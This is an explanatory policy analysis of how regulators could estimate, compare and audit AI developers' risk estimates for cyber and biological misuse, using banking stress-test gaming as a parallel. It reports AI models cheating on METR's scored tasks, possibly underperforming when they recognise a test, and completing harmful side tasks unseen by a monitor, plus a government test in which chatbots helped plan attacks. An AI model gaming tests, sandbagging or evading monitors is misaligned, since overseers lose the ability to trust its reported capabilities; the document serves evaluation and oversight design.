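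The tests also measure planning and practical knowledge but not the physical work, which requires materials, equipment and skills that are hard to learn from text. Models do very well on questions about planning, and on one test of practical virology knowledge the best score about 52%, against about 22% for experts. But if the physical stages stayed as hard as before, a model that raised the chance of success in the planning stage from 50% to 95% would less than double the overall chance. Anterola and colleagues warn that automated laboratories and specialised design software are already making some of the physical work easier, so the physical stages may limit the risk less in future.

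Trials with people come closest to measuring the whole process, but they are small. In Anthropic's trials, experts using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. The figure for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues note that the results came without confidence intervals and that the differences could be noise. A model that recognised the trial as a test might also have given less help than it could.

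The one randomised trial of novices doing laboratory work had 153 participants and used AI models from mid-2025. About four participants with AI (5.2%) completed the full set of tasks, compared with about five without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial can't rule out that the models doubled or halved the success rate. It also can't show what effect models from 2026 would have.

Any figure for expected deaths would depend on guesses about all three parts of the formula. Some researchers attempt conditional estimates. In work cited by Murray and colleagues, Righetti tries to estimate how much the chance of an epidemic would rise if a given share of science students gained the ability to make a dangerous virus. Such an estimate can help a government decide which trial to fund next, even if it is too uncertain to show whether a model is safe to release.

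### Numbers or grades

The main argument for numerical estimates is that events can prove them wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that almost any outcome fits a developer's claim that its model will "significantly" increase cybercrime. A developer that predicts a tenfold increase has to find its mistake if losses stay flat. Numbers also show where experts disagree. Two experts who both call a risk "moderate" may expect very different numbers of attacks, and they won't find out until they write those numbers down.

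This argument works best for large effects. In the invented example, successful attacks rise from 10 a year to 18. Even if nothing changed, chance would produce between 4 and 17 attacks in most years, so a single year's count would barely distinguish a correct estimate from a false alarm. Criminals would also be switching to newer models in the meantime.

The main argument against numerical risk estimates is false precision. A figure such as $67.9 billion looks like a measurement, and people tend to repeat it without the caveats. In their cyber study, Murray and colleagues found that AI increased the estimated harm in seven of nine scenarios, but they advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage. Jackson and colleagues object more fundamentally that the methods used for nuclear plants assume engineers can list the ways a system might fail, which nobody can do for a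 general-purpose AI model. The published support for numerical estimates is also less independent than it looks, because Murray, Touzet and Campos all wrote their papers at SaferAI.

A compromise is to place each risk in a band with defined limits. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and others that does this and records the assumptions behind each placement. Each band covers a wide range of probabilities or harms, so the result doesn't imply more precision than the evidence supports.

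Bands don't remove the uncertainty, though. If each band covered a factor of ten, the example's $16 million estimate would fall between $10 million and $100 million, but its full range would reach into the bands on either side. A developer that reported only the middle band would hide as much uncertainty as one that reported only $16 million. Vague grades such as "moderate" are worse, because a developer can apply them to almost any result.

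For cyber risks, the best choice is probably to publish a numerical range with all its inputs, plus a band for readers who want a quick answer. For biological risks and loss of control, defined grades for each stage are less misleading than a total.

### Who decides how much is acceptable

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) places the choice of risk tolerance in the planning stage, before any analysis. A developer that sets its risk tolerance after seeing its own risk estimate can always set it above that estimate.

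Touzet and colleagues leave that choice to policymakers. One question for them is how to treat rare disasters. A thousand attacks that cost $1 million each and a one-in-ten chance of a $10 billion attack have the same expected harm, but a government might tolerate only the first. It could set one limit on expected harm and another on the chance of a catastrophe. Another question is whether a model's benefits to defenders should count in its favour, given that a developer would be tempted to overstate them.

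A regulator could also set a limit on the test result itself and skip the dollar calculation. Anterola and colleagues propose that a model should need stronger safeguards once its completion rate on the 32-step range is distinguishable from zero at a fixed budget. They base the rule on a confidence interval so that one lucky run won't trigger it. But with the kind of interval they name, a single success in ten attempts already puts the lower end above zero, at about 0.25%, so in practice one completion would be enough. That may be sensible for a dangerous ability, but a regulator should understand this before adopting the rule.

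If the limit is on harm, the regulator has to divide the limit for a whole category among its scenarios. Suppose a legislature accepts $20 million a year in added cyber harm from any one model, and the regulator thinks the extortion scenario accounts for 10% of the total. The limit for that scenario is then $2 million, and the developer in the example exceeds it, with $2.4 million in harm after safeguards. If the scenario accounts for 15%, the limit is $3 million and the same developer is under it. Testing the model can't establish which share is right, so the regulator should set the share in advance and publish its reasons.

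## Comparing the estimates of different developers

Two developers can use the same scenario and report very different risks. In the invented extortion example, the first developer reported $16 million in added harm, based on 1,200 attempts a year instead of 1,000 and a success rate of 1.5% instead of 1%. Suppose a second developer accepts the same baseline and the same $2 million of harm per success, but assumes that attempts stay at 1,000 and finds that 1.1% succeed with its model. Expected harm then rises from $20 million to $22 million a year, so the second developer reports $2 million in added harm.

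The first model now looks eight times as dangerous as the second. If the government tells both developers to assume 1,200 attempts, the second must report $6.4 million and the gap falls to 2.5 times. Other choices give other gaps:

| Attempts assumed | First developer's added harm | Second developer's added harm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each chooses its own | $16 million | $2 million | 8 times |
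| 1,000 for both | $10 million | $2 million | 5 times |
| 1,200 for both | $16 million | $6.4 million | 2.5 times |
| 1,500 for both | $25 million | $13 million | 1.9 times |

The models are the same in every row, so the ratio between two totals is a poor guide to the difference between the models. At 1,200 attempts, each total includes $4 million from the extra attempts alone, which would arise even if the models made no attack more likely to succeed. Without that amount, the first developer's figure is $12 million and the second's is $2.4 million, a ratio of five to one that is the same for any number of attempts. A regulator that wants to compare models should therefore publish the success rates as well as the totals.

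Fixing the number of attempts doesn't explain why one developer found 1.5% and the other 1.1%. The first model may be better at hacking, or the first team may have put more effort into testing. Because small differences at each step of an attack multiply, slightly better prompts might account for the whole gap. Readers can't tell from the two reports which explanation is right.

Safeguards can also reverse the order of the estimates. The first developer's safeguards cut its estimate from $16 million to $2.4 million. If the second developer's safeguards prevent only half the harm, its estimate falls from $6.4 million to $3.2 million, and its model becomes the riskier of the two, although it looked safer without safeguards.

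### One model, two scores

Some of the clearest evidence that the test set-up matters comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. The games don't measure danger. A model gets no instructions and has to work out each game's rules and goal by playing, and its score depends on how few moves it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the games, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two different harnesses (the software that connects a model to a test) and published both results on the same day in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

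Those were the best scores with each harness, and they came from different reasoning settings. With both at the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the gap.

The harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the developer, which preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that earlier work isn't lost. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting.

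OpenAI had seen a smaller version of this effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI ran the comparison itself and had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra also support the finding.

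A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores came from different harnesses. Sol's came from the Standard harness, where Astra had scored 62.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the publication's launch coverage had made this comparison without a warning. Readers of risk reports could easily make the same mistake unless every score appears beside a description of its set-up.

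Results on a simulated network attack would probably depend on memory too, since an attacker needs to remember what it found on the first machine when it reaches the tenth. A shared, simple harness is fairer for comparing models, but a developer's own harness is usually better for estimating harm, because criminals with paid accounts can use many of the same features. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of result, labelled as such, and an AI regulator could require the same, though this would mean running each test twice.

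OpenAI looked for a fault in the puzzle test because the low score surprised it. A developer has much less reason to investigate a surprisingly low score on a test of dangerous abilities, even if it doesn't want to mislead anyone.

### When two developers tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each relaxed some of its external filters so that the other could complete the tests. The companies mostly studied whether models would misbehave, which is different from estimating harm, but the practical problems they ran into would affect almost any comparison.

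Anthropic tested OpenAI's models with software it had built for its own Claude models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of transcripts, almost certainly because the set-up was unfamiliar to them. Another test measured whether a model could complete a harmful side task without a monitoring system noticing. Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, which at face value made them the greater risk. But Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to their own software, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns. The official harness had done the same to GPT-5.6 Sol.

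The choice of test also affected how the models ranked. In much of Anthropic's testing, o3 behaved as well as Claude or better. When a different automated tester used its own method to look for harmful behaviour, o3 no longer had an advantage over the Claude models.

OpenAI's tests had the opposite bias. In one of them, the company replayed to Claude conversations in which human testers had looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so Claude could have had other weaknesses that the test missed. OpenAI (2025) also found that Claude matched o3 in one test of how well safeguards resist misuse, but only after the company allowed for mistakes by the grading software.

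Neither company claimed to have made a precise comparison, even though they had skilled staff, access to each other's models and a chance to exchange results before publication. A regulator who receives two reports written separately has less information for comparing them.

The exercise still produced some useful comparisons. Bowman and colleagues considered the absolute scores from their largest set of tests meaningless, because the scores depended heavily on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts. But they thought that clear differences between models' scores generally reflected differences in behaviour. Such tests may therefore show that one model is worse than another without showing how bad either is.

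### The government's four tests

In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditor that had examined the nuclear regulator's threat scenario, released the results of a covert test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO chose two scenarios, a bombing with mass casualties and an attack on the electricity grid that caused economic harm. Government investigators ran the tests themselves, whereas developers would run them under the proposal, but this is still an example of a government applying its own scenarios to several companies' models.

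The investigators randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario, according to MeriTalk (2026). All four platforms showed some resistance, such as refusing requests, but in less than 12 hours of testing, each supplied information that could help an attacker. GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable.

One failure proves that a platform's safeguards can fail, but it doesn't show how often they fail or whose are weakest. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports four tests, one for each model. A single success in a single attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 2.5%. Because no platform faced both scenarios, any difference between a platform in the bombing test and one in the grid test could mean that one task was easier. GAO, which ran the tests, agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical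 significance and that the results did not support comparisons among platforms.

Anthropic also objected that GAO had not tested anyone working without a model and so couldn't measure uplift. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), GAO accepted the value of a controlled comparison but replied that it had not set out to measure how much time a model might save an attacker. OpenAI complained that the report didn't consistently separate what ChatGPT contributed from what came from the investigators and their outside research. This would be a serious problem for a risk estimate, because a skilled investigator can make a mediocre model look dangerous.

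To compare the platforms, GAO could have run each one through both scenarios ten times and had other investigators attempt each scenario ten times without AI. That would have meant 100 tests instead of four. If each had taken close to 12 hours, the testing would have taken well over 1,000 hours. Ten attempts per combination would still have left wide margins of error.

By the time the report appeared, the companies had also changed their products. OpenAI gave the newer GPT-6 Astra the requests behind 325 responses and said the model generally refused more of them, but GAO's report contained no independent check of this. A regulator that wants a current comparison would have to test every company's models within the same few weeks and publish soon afterwards.

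### Banks with the same borrowers

Bank regulators have measured how much banks disagree when they assess identical risks. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, gave 32 large banks a common list of borrowers made up of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies (*Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)*, 2013). Each bank reported the probability of default for every borrower on the list to which it was exposed. If a bank made its own estimates of how much of a loan it would lose after a default, it reported those too.

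The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky each one was. For many of the governments, the middle half of the banks' estimates of the loss after a default spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. Governments and large companies rarely default, so the banks had few past losses to learn from and relied partly on judgement. Some banks also gave lower default probabilities to borrowers from their own region.

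The committee worked out how much these disagreements mattered for a bank that reported a capital ratio of 10%. If every bank replaced its own risk figures with the group's median, one bank's ratio would fall to 7.8% and another's would rise to 11.8%. The average change was 0.8 percentage points, and the ratios of 22 of the 32 banks changed by less than one point. These results assume that the borrowers on the list were typical of each bank's lending to governments, banks and companies, which the committee could not confirm.

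AI developers' estimates will probably differ more than banks' do. A bank's ratio covers thousands of loans, so an estimate that is too high for one borrower can offset one that is too low for another. A developer that reports on a single ransomware scenario has far fewer chances for its errors to cancel out, and it has even less evidence from past losses than a bank does.

If developers also agree on the order of risks but not on their size, a regulator could use their estimates to decide which dangers to examine first, but couldn't safely use them to enforce a limit. The first developer's estimate of $2.4 million was $0.4 million over the invented limit for the extortion scenario, and a slightly different way of testing could have put it below the limit.

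Money and Banking's *Basel's Refined Capital Requirements* judged that banks' figures for common hypothetical portfolios varied "by more than seems reasonable". According to a regulatory paper carried by Better Regulation, investors lost confidence in capital ratios calculated under the earlier international rules. The paper quotes the Basel Committee, which wrote in 2017 of a "worrying degree of variability" in risk calculations at the peak of the financial crisis. If readers discover that some AI developers' risk figures aren't comparable, they may similarly stop believing the figures of developers who prepare them carefully.

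The committee warned that a bank with unusual figures isn't necessarily wrong. Visits to 12 of the banks helped explain the differences. Some outliers had adjusted their estimates to make up for a lack of reliable data. The AI developer with the highest estimate may have the best testers. A regulator that treated every high figure as an error would encourage developers to report something close to the average.

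### Ways to make estimates comparable

Anterola and colleagues want companies to use the same minimum threshold and the same procedure for measuring it, while remaining free to set stricter thresholds. A regulator could similarly require every developer to submit a standard risk estimate based on the government's inputs and test rules, and allow each to add a second based on its own.

Fixed inputs are the easiest part of making estimates comparable, since the government can supply the number of attempts, the harm per success and the success rate without AI. But an error in one of these figures affects every developer's standard estimate. If criminals actually made 1,500 attempts, both developers' standard estimates would be far too low, and nothing in them would reveal the mistake. The developers' own estimates might reveal it if several developers assumed far more attempts than the government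 did.

Some inputs should still vary with how a company releases its model. A developer that publishes its weights can't exclude criminals or monitor them, so giving it the same allowance for safeguards as a developer that keeps its weights private would understate the risk from its model.

#### A reference model

The government could also choose one reference model for every developer to test alongside its own model. This would work like the banks' common list of borrowers. An open-weight model would be the obvious choice because every developer could run an identical copy. The water scenario already includes such a model as a comparison, but one team runs it for all the developers. If each developer ran it too, any differences between their results would come from how they tested it and from chance.

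Suppose the first developer finds that the reference model raises the success rate in the extortion scenario from 1% to 1.25%, while the second finds a rise to only 1.05%. The first developer has measured five times as much uplift from the same model. Its result for its own model is also five times the second developer's, so differences in testing could explain the whole gap between the two developers' models. If both had instead found that the reference model raised the rate to 1.2%, the first developer's own model would probably be more dangerous than the second's.

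This check can mislead, because a team may know its own model very well and struggle with an unfamiliar one, as Anthropic did with OpenAI's models. A poor result with the reference model would then be weak evidence of how well the team tested its own. The regulator could reduce this problem by supplying working software for the reference model and giving every team the same time to practise. The reference model would also need replacing once attackers had something much better, with the old and new models run side by side, as for a revised scenario.

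#### More runs and minimum effort

Every developer should repeat its tests and publish error bars, but when successes are rare, this takes many attempts. Each developer would need more than 12,000 full attempts to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true success rate of 1.5% from one of 1.1% at the usual standard of statistical significance. The tests on the 32-step network used 10 or 15 attempts per model.

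Comparing the testers on an easier target takes far fewer attempts. If one team can take over a simple network with the reference model 60% of the time and another only 40% of the time, about 100 attempts each would usually be enough to detect the difference. The regulator would then know which team needed help or closer inspection, although it still wouldn't have a precise success rate for the difficult attack.

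Error bars account only for random variation. A thousand more runs of Astra with the Standard harness would have made its 62.7% score more precise without bringing it any closer to the 98.6% it scored with the other harness at the same setting. Two developers using different harnesses could therefore publish narrow error bars that don't overlap, even if their models are equally capable.

A minimum elicitation budget deals with part of that problem by stopping a developer from giving up early, but spending is a poor measure of how well a team tests. With the Standard harness, ARC Prize spent about $50,000 testing Astra with reasoning turned off and got a score of 35.2%. At the maximum reasoning setting, it spent about $26,000 and got 62.7%. Testing with the better harness cost about $17,000.

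A regulator that sets a minimum evaluation budget should also set minimum test conditions. The model should keep its reasoning between steps and have the memory features and tools that paying customers get, unless the scenario rules them out. The regulator should count the budget at public prices, because a developer can run its own model more cheaply than an attacker can. Any minimum will be somewhat arbitrary and will burden small developers more than large ones.

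#### A shared test by a public institute

One institute could test every developer's model with the same staff and rules. The British AI Security Institute has already done this for several OpenAI and Anthropic models on the 32-step network. In the United States, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a voluntary partnership in which the American centre had been evaluating the company's models for more than a year, including for cyber and chemical-biological risks. After its exchange with Anthropic, OpenAI said that more standardised test software would make such work easier and that independent evaluators like these two institutes were particularly valuable for it.

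A single set-up can still favour one company's models, as Anthropic's did. The institute could run each model twice, as ARC Prize did, once with common software and once with the developer's own memory features. Developers would need to help with the second run, and the institute would need time to check that their software didn't give the model answers.

The larger constraint is staff and time. Bowman and colleagues found that coordinating tests between just two companies took substantial logistical work, and they expected openly released test materials to reach more evaluators. An institute with the American centre's $10 million budget probably couldn't run every scenario on every new model before release. It could run one scenario in each risk category and leave the rest to the developers. If its success rate on one of these scenarios were much higher than a developer's, the regulator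 would have reason to ask for the developer's other tests to be repeated.

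## Finding and limiting gaming

When a developer's result differs from an institute's, the developer may have tested in a different way, or it may have gamed the evaluation by improving its reported result without reducing the risk. A regulator can't tell which from the gap alone, so it has to look for other signs, which depend on how the developer got the better result.

### Four routes

The simplest way for a developer to game a risk report is to choose favourable assumptions. It might assume few attackers, little damage from each attack and monitoring that catches most misuse, and be able to defend each figure separately. The sign of this is that nearly all its judgement calls lower the estimated risk. If ten independent assumptions were each equally likely to fall above or below the median of other companies' figures, nine or more would fall on the low-risk side only about 1% of the time.

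A developer can also put little effort into testing. Its staff might use basic prompts, leave out useful tools or stop while the score is still rising, and every sentence in its report could still be true. One sign of weak testing is that outsiders get much better results from the same model, as they did with GPT-4 Turbo. Another is that scores are still climbing steeply at the largest budget the developer tried.

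Once a scenario is public, a developer can train its model or add safeguards for that scenario alone. For example, the developer could teach the model to refuse anything about water pumps but still help with the same attack on a gas company. Such refusals reduce the risk much less than the test result suggests, because they fail on variants that the developer hasn't seen.

The remaining route is evaluation awareness, which can distort results without anyone at the company intending it. A model that recognises a test may refuse more often than it would with a real user, or do worse at a dangerous task than it could, so even an honest developer can report a wrong result. The sign of this is that the model behaves differently on an obviously artificial test than on one that closely resembles ordinary use.

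A government-set threat scenario limits one way to game an evaluation, because the developer can no longer choose a weak attacker or an easy period. It does almost nothing to stop a developer from putting little effort into its tests unless the government also sets minimum test conditions.

A government-set scenario makes the other two routes to gaming easier. Every developer knows which attack the regulator will ask about, so developers gain more from preparing for that attack than for others. The scenario and the public discussion of it will also end up in training data, so later models may recognise it.

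### What banks did

The best evidence of gaming comes from banking, because economists can check a bank's figure against other banks' figures for the same borrower, or against figures from the bank's own earlier methods.

In *Modeling Your Stress Away*, Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018) compared the 2014 and 2016 rounds of the European stress test, in which banks use their own models. They used each bank's projected losses by country and type of loan, which the European Banking Authority publishes, to estimate how those losses responded to growth, inflation and unemployment in each round. They could then calculate the losses a bank would have projected in the 2016 scenario if it had kept its 2014 model.

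The 2016 scenario was milder overall but harsher for some banks. Model changes reduced projected losses most at the banks the scenario would have hurt most. In *How EU banks modelled their stress away* (2018), a summary of the same research, Niepmann and Stebunovs estimate that total projected losses would have been about 28% higher with the old models. For the ten banks that gained most, the changes were worth an average of 15% of their core capital.

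Investors don't seem to have believed these banks had become safer. After the results came out, share prices rose more at banks whose model changes had cut their losses more, but so did the cost of insuring those banks' debt against default. That makes sense if investors expected supervisors to require less capital, which would leave more money for shareholders and less protection for lenders.

In *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny on banks' risk-taking*, Kok, Müller and Pancaro (2019) repeated the analysis for the European Central Bank with confidential data on 85 banks. They found the same pattern, and it largely held in the banks' original submissions, before supervisors corrected them. They cautioned that the method takes no account of the default rates each bank started from, and that banks may have changed their models for other reasons. The pattern looks like gaming,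 but nobody observed a bank deciding to do it.

Two other studies deal with the risk figures that banks use for their everyday capital requirements. German banks started to set these requirements with their own models in 2007, one group of loans at a time, so for several years a bank's estimate of a borrower's default risk affected its capital requirements for some loans but not others. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared estimates for the same firm in the same year and found that banks put the chance of default 22% to 29% lower where the estimate affected their capital requirements.

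Interest rates on those loans were similar to or higher than rates on the others, which suggests the banks knew the loans were no safer. Using actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates would have raised the required capital for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The understatement was largest where banks had the most to gain from it.

Yet Behn and colleagues found no significant drop in the estimate when an existing loan moved to the new system. The errors were worse for loans made in the year after the reform than in the year before. They argue that the reform changed banks' incentives, and that the models then became worse at measuring risk. If AI developers behave similarly, an investigator may never find an instruction to lower an estimate. A team under pressure could repeatedly choose the more convenient of two defensible methods and believe each choice was right.

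American banks often share large loans, so several banks estimate the same borrower's risk. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared these estimates using reports from 15 banks between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower risk, by as much as one percentage point across a portfolio, which is a large difference given that the median estimate for a loan was 0.7%. This pattern was concentrated among borrowers without publicly traded shares, where banks have more discretion and outsiders have less information.

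Disagreement between estimates doesn't by itself prove gaming. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found wide differences among the risk estimates of nine large American banks, but only a few banks gave systematically high or low estimates of the chance of default. A regulator should worry more about a developer whose estimates are always low than about one whose estimates are sometimes low and sometimes high.

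Banks have probably gamed the Federal Reserve's own stress test far less than the European one. The Fed calculates the losses itself, writes new scenarios every year and for a long time did not fully publish its models, so banks had less to adjust. But this is weak evidence that gaming would be limited in a regime where developers do the calculation.

Even the Federal Reserve's stress test results became predictable. In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, Glasserman and Tangirala (2015) found that the losses projected for 18 large banks in 2013 and 2014 were almost perfectly correlated (0.99). This doesn't necessarily mean the banks did anything wrong, because loan portfolios change slowly. But a bank that can predict its result might choose investments that do well in the test and move its risks to places the test doesn't cover. Glasserman and Tangirala did not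 measure whether banks had done this.

### What has gone wrong in AI tests

Nobody has done a comparable study of AI developers' risk estimates, since few developers have published numerical estimates. The evidence so far is about test scores.

SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 programming problems that developers used for years to compare their models. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of it and said the scores were no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Leading models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI also checked 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Because the exposure raised scores and the faulty tests lowered them, readers couldn't tell whether a given score was too high or too low.

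Public problems can get into training data by accident. In a test of dangerous abilities, this would usually make a model look more dangerous than it is, which at least errs on the side of caution. In a test of refusals, it would make the model look safer than it is.

Models also cheat, which to testers means getting a good score without doing the task as intended. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, its estimates were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. Counting those attempts as successes rather than failures raises the estimate. METR did not consider the figures robust, and it regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

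A developer that wanted a low risk estimate could count every attempt in which the model cheated as a failure. That choice is defensible, because a model that tampers with the scoring hasn't shown that it can do the task. But the model has found and exploited a weakness in a computer system, which is worrying in a test of hacking or loss of control. The scenario should therefore specify how to count cheating, and developers should report how often it happened and what the result would be if it were counted the other way.

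Evaluation awareness is harder to measure. Developers' recent system cards commonly report how often a model writes in its reasoning that it might be in a test. These counts can miss cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't write that down. Some developers also dampen the internal signals linked to this recognition and check whether the model then behaves worse. Each company uses its own tests and counting method, so the published rates are a poor basis for ranking models.

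Comparing conversations in which a model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't can also mislead, because the most artificial tests are often the most extreme. A better method is to put the same request in two settings, such as a bare question and the middle of a long, realistic task for a customer. If the model refuses the bare question far more often, the regulator should base the estimate on the realistic version.

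### Checking with unseen variants

A regulator can check whether a developer has prepared its model only for the published requests by withholding some variants. Suppose it publishes 100 harmful requests based on the water scenario and withholds another 100. The developer's model refuses 98 of the published requests and 80 of the withheld ones, a gap of 18 percentage points.

The standard error measures how much such a gap typically varies by luck:

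√(0.98 × 0.02 / 100 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 100) ≈ 0.042

The standard error is 4.2 percentage points, so the gap is about four standard errors, far more than chance would normally produce. The true gap is plausibly between about 10 and 26 points.

Comparing 98% with 80% understates the difference in risk, because the share of harmful requests that get through rises from 2% to 20%. If a criminal tries five different requests and the results are independent, the chance of getting at least one answer is about 10% at the published set's rate and 67% at the unseen set's rate.

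The unseen requests might be harder to recognise as harmful. To rule this out, the regulator should write all 200 requests first and choose at random which ones to publish. It can also test a model that the developer finished before publication on both sets. If the older model shows a gap of one point and the new one a gap of 18, the cause is probably something that happened after publication.

That still wouldn't prove bad faith, because the published requests could have entered the training data by accident. Even without knowing which happened, the regulator can require the developer to use the 80% figure in its risk estimate, since real criminals won't limit themselves to the published wording.

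The regulator needs larger sets of requests to detect smaller gaps. It would need more than 400 requests of each kind to distinguish reliably between refusal rates of 95% and 90%. A hundred rewordings of ten basic requests also provide much less information than a hundred separate requests. The check is weaker still for simulated network attacks, because each attempt is expensive and this limits how many can be run. If a model took over the published network in two of ten attempts and an unseen one in six of ten, the difference could be due to chance.

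Across the variants, the regulator should also change the things a narrow safeguard might depend on, such as the industry, the language and the order of the steps, and keep the attacker and the difficulty the same. The regulator would probably learn nothing new from variants that changed only the name of the water company and the number of its customers, much as the Fed's second recession scenario added little information.

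A held-out set of requests is useful only while the developer hasn't seen it. If the developer runs the test on its own servers, it can record every request. The regulator could use each request once and then publish it, but it would constantly have to write new ones. Alternatively, the regulator could run the test itself. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional account of how the group's proposed law might work, government specialists test a model in an isolated environment that the government controls. The developer supplies the model and computing power and then stays out of the room. This keeps the requests secret, but the government has to protect the model from theft.

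Secrecy does little about evaluation awareness. A model may never have seen a particular request and still recognise the style of a test.

### Supervisors' own estimates

The natural check on favourable assumptions is a challenger model. The European Central Bank uses such models to question banks' projections. If a bank still can't justify its figure after up to three rounds of questions, supervisors tell it to accept the supervisors' figure.

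The 2016 figures that Niepmann and Stebunovs studied had already been through this process, so challenger models didn't remove the pattern. But they may have led banks to hold safer assets. Kok and colleagues compared 63 banks that took part in the test with 69 smaller ones that didn't. They found that the tested banks afterwards reduced the average riskiness of their assets, on the scale regulators use, by 4.2 percentage points relative to the untested banks. Among the tested banks, those that received more queries than the median reduced it by 5.6 points more than the others.

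The European Central Bank published that assessment of its own supervision, and supervisors had not chosen the tested banks at random. A later version, *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny in the EU-wide stress test* (Kok, Müller and colleagues, 2023), found no similar effect from higher capital charges or from publishing results, so questions from supervisors seem to have changed banks' behaviour more than either. The paper also found that scrutiny worked only at banks that already had a strong culture of managing risk, so it may have the least effect at companies with a weak one, which need it most.

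An AI regulator's first challenger model could be a spreadsheet that applies the same formula to every developer's test scores and flags any developer whose own risk estimate is far below the result. This would catch a company that assumed too few attackers, but not one that tested badly, because the spreadsheet would use the same flawed scores. Plosser and Santos also warn that formal comparisons may lead banks to report what they expect other banks to report.

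### Who chooses the evaluator

Someone other than the developer has to test the model to find out whether the developer put too little effort into its evaluation, and the result may depend on who pays the tester. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage-backed securities, and the agencies gave high ratings to many securities that later failed.

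Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had been hiring their own pollution auditors when the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a different arrangement. Auditors were assigned to factories at random, received a fixed fee from a common fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. They reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much random assignment alone achieved.

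For AI, a regulator could charge developers a fee, keep a list of approved evaluators and assign one to each model. But few people can test whether a frontier model could help with biological weapons, and some of them have worked for a developer or would like to. A purely random choice might also assign a network specialist to judge a biology test. The regulator could choose at random among evaluators who are qualified for the risk category and have had no recent business with the company. It should also repeat a few of their tests, because assigned evaluators can be lazy too.

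### Examiners on site

Permanent examiners can notice things that no report contains. In a fictional account from Americans for Responsible Innovation, 10 to 12 government examiners work inside each large developer. They notice when a test that used to take six weeks takes two, and they can ask why. They also estimate each quarter how much of the company's research its AI systems do without people, and the regulator compares these estimates with the company's figures.

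The story isn't evidence that this would work, but the European results give some support to the idea that close contact with supervisors changes behaviour. Examiners could find signs of low effort and convenient assumptions by seeing which tests the staff abandoned, which results they left out and how many versions of an estimate they calculated before choosing one.

Placing 10 to 12 examiners at each of twelve developers would take 120 to 144 people. At an assumed $200,000 a person, they would cost $24 million to $29 million a year, more than twice the American testing centre's whole budget. Examiners who spend years in one company may also come to see things as its staff do, so the regulator would have to move them from time to time and lose some of their knowledge.

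### Comparing estimates with later incidents

Behn and colleagues knew how many borrowers had later defaulted, so they could show that German banks' estimates were too low. AI regulators will rarely have that many events to check estimates against.

The parts of an estimate are easier to check than the total. Suppose a developer estimates that about two criminal groups a year will get past its monitoring and use the model for a month or more. Police and security researchers then find seven in one year. If the true average were two, a year with seven or more would occur less than once in 200 years, so the developer's figure is almost certainly too low. Finding only one group would prove much less, because others may have gone unnoticed.

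This check works for all four routes because it doesn't depend on how the estimate came to be wrong. But it is slow, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time the evidence arrives, so the comparison is mainly useful for correcting the developer's next estimate. A regulator could require any developer with a record of underestimates to raise its figures by a set factor until its predictions improve.

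### Why heavier consequences make it worse

Plosser and Santos noted that American banks faced no specified penalty when their risk models performed badly. They point to a principle from research on self-reporting, which is that the expected punishment has to be larger than the cost of telling the truth. In symbols, a company that cares only about money will report honestly if

d × F > G

where d is the chance that the regulator catches the gaming, F is the penalty and G is what the company gains from the better result.

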